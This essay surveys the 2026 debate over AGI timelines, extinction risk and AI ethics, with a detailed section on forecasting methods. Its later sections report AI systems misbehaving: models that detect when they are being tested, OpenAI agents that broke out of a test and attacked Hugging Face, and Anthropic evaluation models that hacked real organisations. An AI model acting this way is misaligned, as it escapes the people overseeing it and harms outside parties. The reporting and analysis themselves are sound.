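# AGI within fifty years, the fear that it will go rogue, and whether that fear distracts from AI's present effects

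## The dispute and its three claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build it, and some of their own researchers fear that people will lose control of it. Critics answer that this fear draws attention, money and lawmaking away from the present harms of AI systems, such as discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost work. The two sides have argued for more than a decade, and in September 2026 the argument reached the US Senate and a very large audience.

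Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain, a higher bar than AGI. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It can be fairly harmless, as when a chatbot flatters someone who wanted an honest opinion. A system has gone rogue when it pursues aims its operators did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a future where people survive but never regain control of their own affairs.

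### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he used the social network X to accuse both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up his equity to leave. He decided to go because of the pressure to win and because models had become harder to monitor, partly because they now detect when someone is testing them.

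Colleagues backed him the same night in posts collected by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and said that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Axios thought Congress should hear the warnings, but acknowledged that statements this vague are impossible to check.

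A day later the BBC programme *Newsnight* put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI and who left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers. Hinton called it "not unreasonable". According to a fuller account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he added that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate, though 1% would be a silly answer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. This is a slightly different worry, since loss of control need not mean that everyone dies.

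On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an AI slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for it because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempted deal with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him almost at once, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump disagreed on the Sunday, saying that whoever wins AI wins and that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that "won't happen".

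Coxon does not deserve credit for the executives' change of tone. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a July petition asking the US government to help pace AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted that passage two days before the resignation.

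Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 and about 1 million for one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown over the year, and partly to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep meeting it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the view count is no evidence either way about extinction.

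Critics also responded quickly. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) argued that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. Marcus still had some sympathy for Coxon. He thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level, and valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the two companies think. The science writer Philip Ball had less sympathy, and stated his complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). In October, his *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists had let it do so.

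Views of the risk did not follow party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called it "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Trump and Ball both dismissed the danger, but for nearly opposite reasons. Trump wanted American companies to keep their lead, and Ball wanted people to stop taking those companies at their word.

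### Earlier rounds

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and for some years that was a common view among people who built AI. Opinion shifted after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the loss of control over AI, but also propaganda and the loss of jobs. No major laboratory paused. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was deliberately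 kept to one sentence so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. So did Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. Critics, some of them at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should concentrate on known risks instead of speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, answered that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks are urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

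### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, are behind these exchanges. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until he started working in the field at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, and thinks the remark is exaggerated but has more truth in it than one would like.

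By his account, AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and with how to keep such a system from acting on goals that clash with human values. The field includes METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Hubinger's work at Anthropic. AI ethics deals with the technology now in use: biased systems and their effect on social justice, deepfakes and misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, and the energy used to train and run models. Timnit Gebru is among its best-known figures. She co-wrote an influential paper on the biases of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and traced them to a choice of speed over safety. She lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper. According to Time's profile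 of her, Gebru says that Google fired her and Google says that she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

Writers often call the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". Häggström wants to drop the labels because many people who fear an AI takeover now expect the decisive years to come within this decade. The two fields also overlap. Both are concerned with language models that deceive their users, and some researchers work in both.

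Häggström finds that the hostility runs mostly one way. People in AI ethics regularly ask the safety side to be quieter, while the reverse request is rare. He says openly that he sympathizes with AI safety, so readers may want to discount this somewhat. A simpler explanation than temperament is that a side that already has the public's attention has little reason to ask the other to be quieter.

### Three claims that come apart

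Episodes like the one in September run together three claims that need different evidence:

- AGI will arrive within some decades.
- AI of that power may go rogue, with results as bad as extinction.
- Concern about this reduces what people do about present harms. This is the distraction claim.

Whether AGI is coming is a question about technology, and the answer depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, so a system could match skilled people at every desk job and still not meet the charter's definition. Some critics doubt that AGI is defined well enough to forecast. *#TeamHuman*, UC Davis School of Law's announcement of a talk by Gebru, describes AGI as "an undefined system which seemingly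 can do any task under any circumstance".

A person can expect AGI soon without fearing it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2024 that within about five years AI would do well on any test people could set it, which is AGI by one fairly generous definition. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports that in September 2026 Huang said Hinton's predictions were all wrong and the extinction figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He gives a number, now 10% to 20% over the coming decades, to convey that the danger is serious, just as a 10% chance of rolling over would be serious enough to keep anyone from getting into a car. Hubinger's figure looks close to Hinton's but covers a single decade, so the two are not estimates of the same thing. The disagreement is about what capable machines would do and whether anyone could stop them,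 and even a very good forecast of when they will arrive cannot settle that.

The fear also doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. According to 凤凰网, Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or less. An AI doesn't strictly have to be AGI to go rogue, either. As Futrelle remarks, the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no superhuman intelligence, but they still did things nobody had asked them to do.

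The distraction claim concerns what editors print, what legislators take up and what funders pay for. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, complains that talk of doom is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% could agree, because a real danger can still take up more than its share of the news, or be covered in a way that helps nobody. Someone can also believe in the danger and reject the complaint, as Hendrycks does. Hinton ranks the takeover of humanity as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he also says that people need to confront bias and discrimination urgently.

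The claims are related, but less closely than the polemics suggest. If AI cannot go rogue, then effort spent on preventing it is mostly wasted, and there is a strong case for spending it elsewhere. But proof that talk of extinction had deprived research on discrimination of funding would not change the probability of extinction. When Ball writes of "apocalyptic fantasies" and "distraction", he is making two separate charges, and he needs an argument for each.

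When AGI will arrive matters most for deciding what to do. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he wanted the extra time, since researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he also wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. How long they have to make those choices depends on when AGI arrives.

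## What it means to forecast AGI within fifty years, and how good such forecasts are

A forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive within fifty years means that it will arrive by 2076. Checking this claim requires a test for AGI that outsiders can apply. To be useful for planning, the forecast must also give the probability, for each year, that AGI will have arrived by then. People in the field call this set of probabilities a timeline. Newspapers usually print only its median, the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

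Two people can share a median forecast of 2050 for AGI while one gives a 2% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 25%. They disagree about most of what a government would want to know. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore advises against quoting a median alone and suggests giving at least two points, such as the years in which the chance reaches 20% and 80%.

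### Three tests

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI venues within the past year. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore work where being human is the point, such as jury service, to consider what would be feasible whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is a very demanding test, because "every task" includes manual work. Respondents thought AI was about 17 years from being able to wire a new house, and an AI that excelled at physics would still fail the test if it couldn't do that more cheaply than an electrician.

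The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of AI experts every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This test is easier than the researchers' because it needs no robots and lets the system cost more than a person, but harder because the system must outperform people at the 90th percentile of their profession. A model that a company keeps for its own use does not count, which could matter if companies hold back their strongest systems.

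The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, devotes most of its modelling to a milestone before AGI that it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such an AI might still be very bad at other work, such as running a hospital ward. The group models it because software is a large part of AI research, so an AI that writes all of it could bring more general systems sooner. The group defines AGI separately, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

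Surveys can use the same name for different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, also uses the term HLMI, but its definition requires machines to beat only the median paid worker, and on only 90% of economically relevant tasks. A forecast date for one version of HLMI therefore doesn't apply to the other, although charts often show the two side by side.

### How much the wording matters

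Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents when it would be feasible for machines to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. They called this the full automation of labour. The 50% year was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 given for tasks, even though the two dates ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

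These two years, often called medians, are medians of an averaged forecast, not the answers of a median researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found the same gap among 352 respondents in 2016. It puts even odds on the automation of all occupations 122 years ahead, but only 45 years ahead, in 2061, for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or think about adoption despite the instructions. The occupation group was also asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before the general question, and thinking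 about real jobs may have made them more cautious.

A subtler change of wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, while the other half were given a year and asked for a probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

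Some respondents had to estimate the chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within fifty years. Their median answer, in Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw data, was 10%. This is about as close as any survey has come to asking researchers whether AGI will arrive within fifty years, and most of them thought it unlikely. Other respondents had to name the year in which that chance would reach 50%, and their median answer was seventy years away. This is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance after fifty years unless respondents expected a great deal to happen in the last two decades.

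Adamczewski's analysis merges the task and occupation questions and takes the median of the respondents' curves, where Grace and colleagues took the mean. The chance of full automation then reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The choice matters because a minority who are sure that automation is near can raise the mean in the early years, and a minority who think it almost impossible can hold it down in the late ones. On the occupation question, the mean curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method, and chose it partly for convenience. The respondents' disagreement may be the more useful finding. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

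### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts put 25% on its arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those three dates are conditional, since they leave out every future in which the century ends without AGI. To get ordinary probabilities, one multiplies each by the chance that AGI arrives this century at all:

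- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
- by 2100: 0.80

The fifty years from 2026 end in 2076, between 2065 and 2100, so the chance of AGI within fifty years lies between 60% and 80%. If the last 20 points are spread evenly over those 35 years, the chance is about 66%. The panel's figures give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, lower than the even odds suggested by the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s.

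Multiplying the medians gives only a rough answer, because the expert with the median view on whether AGI will come may not have the median view on when. Suppose three panelists give 30%, 80% and 95% to AGI this century, and, if it comes, 90%, 50% and 75% to its coming by 2065. The medians are 80% and 75%, and their product is 60%. But the panelists' own products are 27%, 40% and 71%, with a median of 40%. The error disappears if ranking the panelists by how confident they are of AGI gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That seems likely to be roughly true of a real panel, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

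The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is different from the chance that it will exist. Forecasters ask questions in this form because somebody has to settle them, but a panel can be slow to recognize AGI or too quick to declare it. An earlier question from the same panel had a worse version of this problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that respondents had guessed what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of 2030, and that the institute had reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who expects 23% of a panel to choose an answer does not necessarily think that answer has a 23% chance of being true. The institute changed the wording of its report. The 2026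 AGI question does ask for a probability, but a footnote in the same post describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test than the one in the main text.

With those reservations, the answers to "how likely is AGI within fifty years?" can be put next to each other.

| Question | Chance by about 2076 |
|---|---|
| All occupations, asked directly about fifty years (Adamczewski) | 10% |
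| All occupations, averaged curves (Grace and colleagues) | between 20% and 50% |
| Tasks and occupations merged (Adamczewski) | about 50% |
| All tasks, averaged curves (Grace and colleagues) | between 50% and 80% |
| Non-physical work, expert panel of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | between 60% and 80% |

The first four rows use 2023 answers from overlapping groups of researchers, so the differences among these rows come mostly from wording and arithmetic, and very little from new evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 65% estimate that powerful planning systems will be feasible by 2070 is near the bottom line of the table.

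### The record in both directions

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person. Language models reached roughly that standard in the mid-2020s, about 25 years late, and few people concluded that AGI had arrived. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a bolder forecast that proved less accurate. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is nearly the test that Grace and colleagues use, but by 1985 machines could do hardly any of that work.

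In a study published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like amateurs', as were failed predictions and those whose dates had not yet passed. This is what one would expect if people pick a date that is near enough to interest others but that will not soon prove them wrong.

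The current figures are still partly open to this suspicion, since the 2023 survey's 2047 was 24 years away at the time and the 2026 panel's 2050 is also 24 years away. But the distance in the researchers' surveys has been shrinking, which would not happen if the date simply receded by a year every year. The 50% year for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years off in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The drop between 2022 and 2023 is a little worrying, though. The estimate had moved by one year in the previous six, then moved by thirteen in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That could be a sensible response to surprising news, but it also suggests that the earlier estimate had little basis.

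More recent forecasts have mostly erred on the slow side. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions could be scored. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. On AI both did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that language models scored well above expectations on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

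*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average, but AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

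Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. The median answer in a similar survey in December 2024, which Todd cites, was about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

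Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and 7 points too high on one made up of real programming problems. They also expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by then, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

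Turing's and Simon's contemporaries expected machines with general abilities too soon, whereas forecasters in the 2020s mostly expected AI to reach particular scores, prizes and revenue later than it did. The recent errors don't show that current AGI forecasts are too late by a similar margin, because people disagree about how far a perfect FrontierMath score is from AGI. In the Epoch AI data, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as people who expected it later, so one year's scores give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

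The errors still matter, because a forecaster who thought a solution to a Millennium problem was nearly thirty years off, and AGI even further, now has one less reason to put AGI that late. The 2023 answers in the table should probably move somewhat earlier, but nobody can say by how much.

### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely, but most of the range now falls within fifty years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review of forecasting methods, puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s and gives the same decade for models that extrapolate from computing power. It also notes that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term.

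The AI Futures Project is earlier than that. Its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In a mid-2026 update they added a simple way of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. They start from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, where 2 means that a programmer with AI works twice as fast as one without it. Call the present speed-up *u* and the speed-up at which human programmers become dispensable *U*. If the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the waiting time in months is

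*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, set *u* to 2, *U* to 20 and *d* to 5 months. That gives a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around 2028.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. The estimate of *d* relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or about three and a half after a correction for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the doubling slower. The staff probably overstate the speed-up, but he thinks the doubling time would still be short unless they had been overstating it by significantly more over time. A study by METR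 measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With *u* at 1.04, the wait becomes about 44 months. If the doubling time is also ten months, the wait is more than seven years. Even those inputs lead to the mid-2030s, because anything that keeps doubling gets large fairly soon. The main uncertainty is whether the doubling continues. One of the group's three forecasters thought the full model overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All of the group's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is not what Amodei and others were calling for in September.

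The group has also checked its own earlier scenario. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described how AI might go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, but they have graded only its early part, and it predicts faster progress after that.

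That steep part depends on AI doing AI research, since better AI could then produce still better AI with less and less human help. The most direct figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

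A doubling in seven months is fast, and it fits the earlier forecasts better than the later ones. But it is a company's estimate about its own staff, who choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise could come from researchers learning what the agents are good at. An afternoon's task is also much shorter than a research programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress will speed up enough for two years to bring as much as the six from 2018 to 2024 did. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outdoes human researchers on projects lasting a month. Some forecasters would therefore change their estimates if AI could manage longer tasks, and the length it can manage is growing quickly. In spring 2026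 the institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take an expert 3.4 hours. METR credited a model with just over three hours before the survey had closed.

Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of what had happened in mathematics. Two weeks later Patel published a debate with the researcher Ege Erdil, who has long been among the more cautious forecasters. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosive improvement before 2029 that would leave AI better than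 any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Erdil is a sceptic among these forecasters, and his median is still 36 years inside the fifty-year limit. Among people who forecast AI closely, the disagreement is mostly about whether AGI will come around 2030, around 2040 or after mid-century. The expert panel is more cautious, giving AGI a 40% chance by 2050. It is also less sure that AGI would change everything at once. Its figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but its members gave only an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans.

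### What the sceptics say

Sceptics reasonably point out that the people who promise AGI soon have a poor record and an interest in the answer. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, four of which had failed. Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

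Five predictions are a small sample, and the site collects the most prominent ones, which are likely to be among the rashest. Todd looked at a broader set and concluded that company leaders had been too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they promised within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Superforecasters and the public, who had no stake in the companies, were too pessimistic, and by a larger margin. This is a decent defence of the leaders' forecasts for a year or two ahead, but a weaker one of their longer forecasts. Someone who always predicts fast progress will seem right after 18 months of fast progress, but would have seemed wrong in 1985.

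Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company staff may be better informed, because they use models that nobody else has seen, but their colleagues and financial interests may also make them more inclined to expect such growth. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

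Some outsiders think that the main method of improving AI is running out. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that the panel behind Stanford's hundred-year study of AI reported in November that scaling, which improves models with more data and computing power, is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Todd answers that the four things that drove progress in early 2025 have all kept working: larger initial training, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and better software around the model. So far, the results in mathematics and programming favour Todd on the question of limits. Whether AI pays its way is a separate question, because a technology can improve very fast while losing money.

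A more fundamental objection is that benchmarks are not jobs. A benchmark has clear instructions and a quick way to check the answer. As Epoch AI notes, even a test built to track AI research consists of well-defined problems with good feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed largely about this. Erdil expected benchmark scores to rise no more slowly than Lifland did, but he thought the gains were weaker evidence that AGI was approaching. Before he changed his mind, Patel similarly argued that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Todd acknowledges that AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment, though most forecasters had not expected any by now.

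The best reply comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The study collected over 60,000 of these evaluations. In spring 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. Progress was broad and steady across occupations, which one would not expect if companies were merely tuning their models to a few famous tests. If the trend holds, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Revenue is further evidence of progress, since it has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected and customers presumably pay for something they can use.

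Neither kind of evidence covers whole jobs. Mertens and colleagues studied only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and they counted a minimally sufficient result as a success. Jobs also combine tasks. If a piece of work needs ten steps, each step succeeds independently, and nobody catches mistakes along the way, then a success rate of 88% per step gives an error-free result only 28% of the time. At 97% per step, the figure is 74%. The institute's test also sets a higher standard than minimal sufficiency, because the system has to beat the best tenth of professionals. But the ten-step calculation would not apply to AI that checks and corrects its own work, and the growing length of the software tasks that models complete suggests that they increasingly do this. The forecasts for 2030 depend on that ability carrying over by then from programming and mathematics to work where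 nobody can check the answer quickly, while the forecasts for 2076 allow fifty years for it.

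## What "going rogue" means, and the case that AI will do so

A rogue AI system must both pursue aims nobody intended and be hard to stop. Many programs meet only one of these conditions. A chatbot that flatters its users may be pursuing an unintended aim, but it is not rogue, because its developer can withdraw it within hours. A computer worm that does what its author wanted is not rogue either, even if it is nearly impossible to stop.

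The worm is a case of misuse. When a criminal tells an AI to break into a bank and it obeys, the aim comes from a person. An ordinary malfunction has no aim behind it. If a navigation system mistakenly sends a lorry towards a low bridge and someone closes the road, the system won't seek out another low bridge. A rogue system would look for a way round the closure, because the closure blocks something it is pursuing. A rough test, then, is to block the behaviour and see whether the system finds another way to the same result.

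People could also lose control without any system going rogue. Suppose banks, courts and armies hand more of their decisions to AI each year, because it decides faster and usually better, until nobody can do the work or check it. The outcome may be as hard to reverse as a coup, even though every system has done what its owners asked. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, would call this a loss of autonomy if people could no longer make meaningful choices about their own future, and they count that as a way of not surviving. The usual argument for expecting rogue AI doesn't cover this case.

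### A break-in under false instructions

A series of accidents at Anthropic tests the definition of going rogue. The company measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises, the models did have internet access, and some broke into real organisations' systems.

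Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. On this reading, if a model mistook a real company for part of the test, it was pursuing the aim Anthropic had given it, and the fault lay with whoever left the connection open. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

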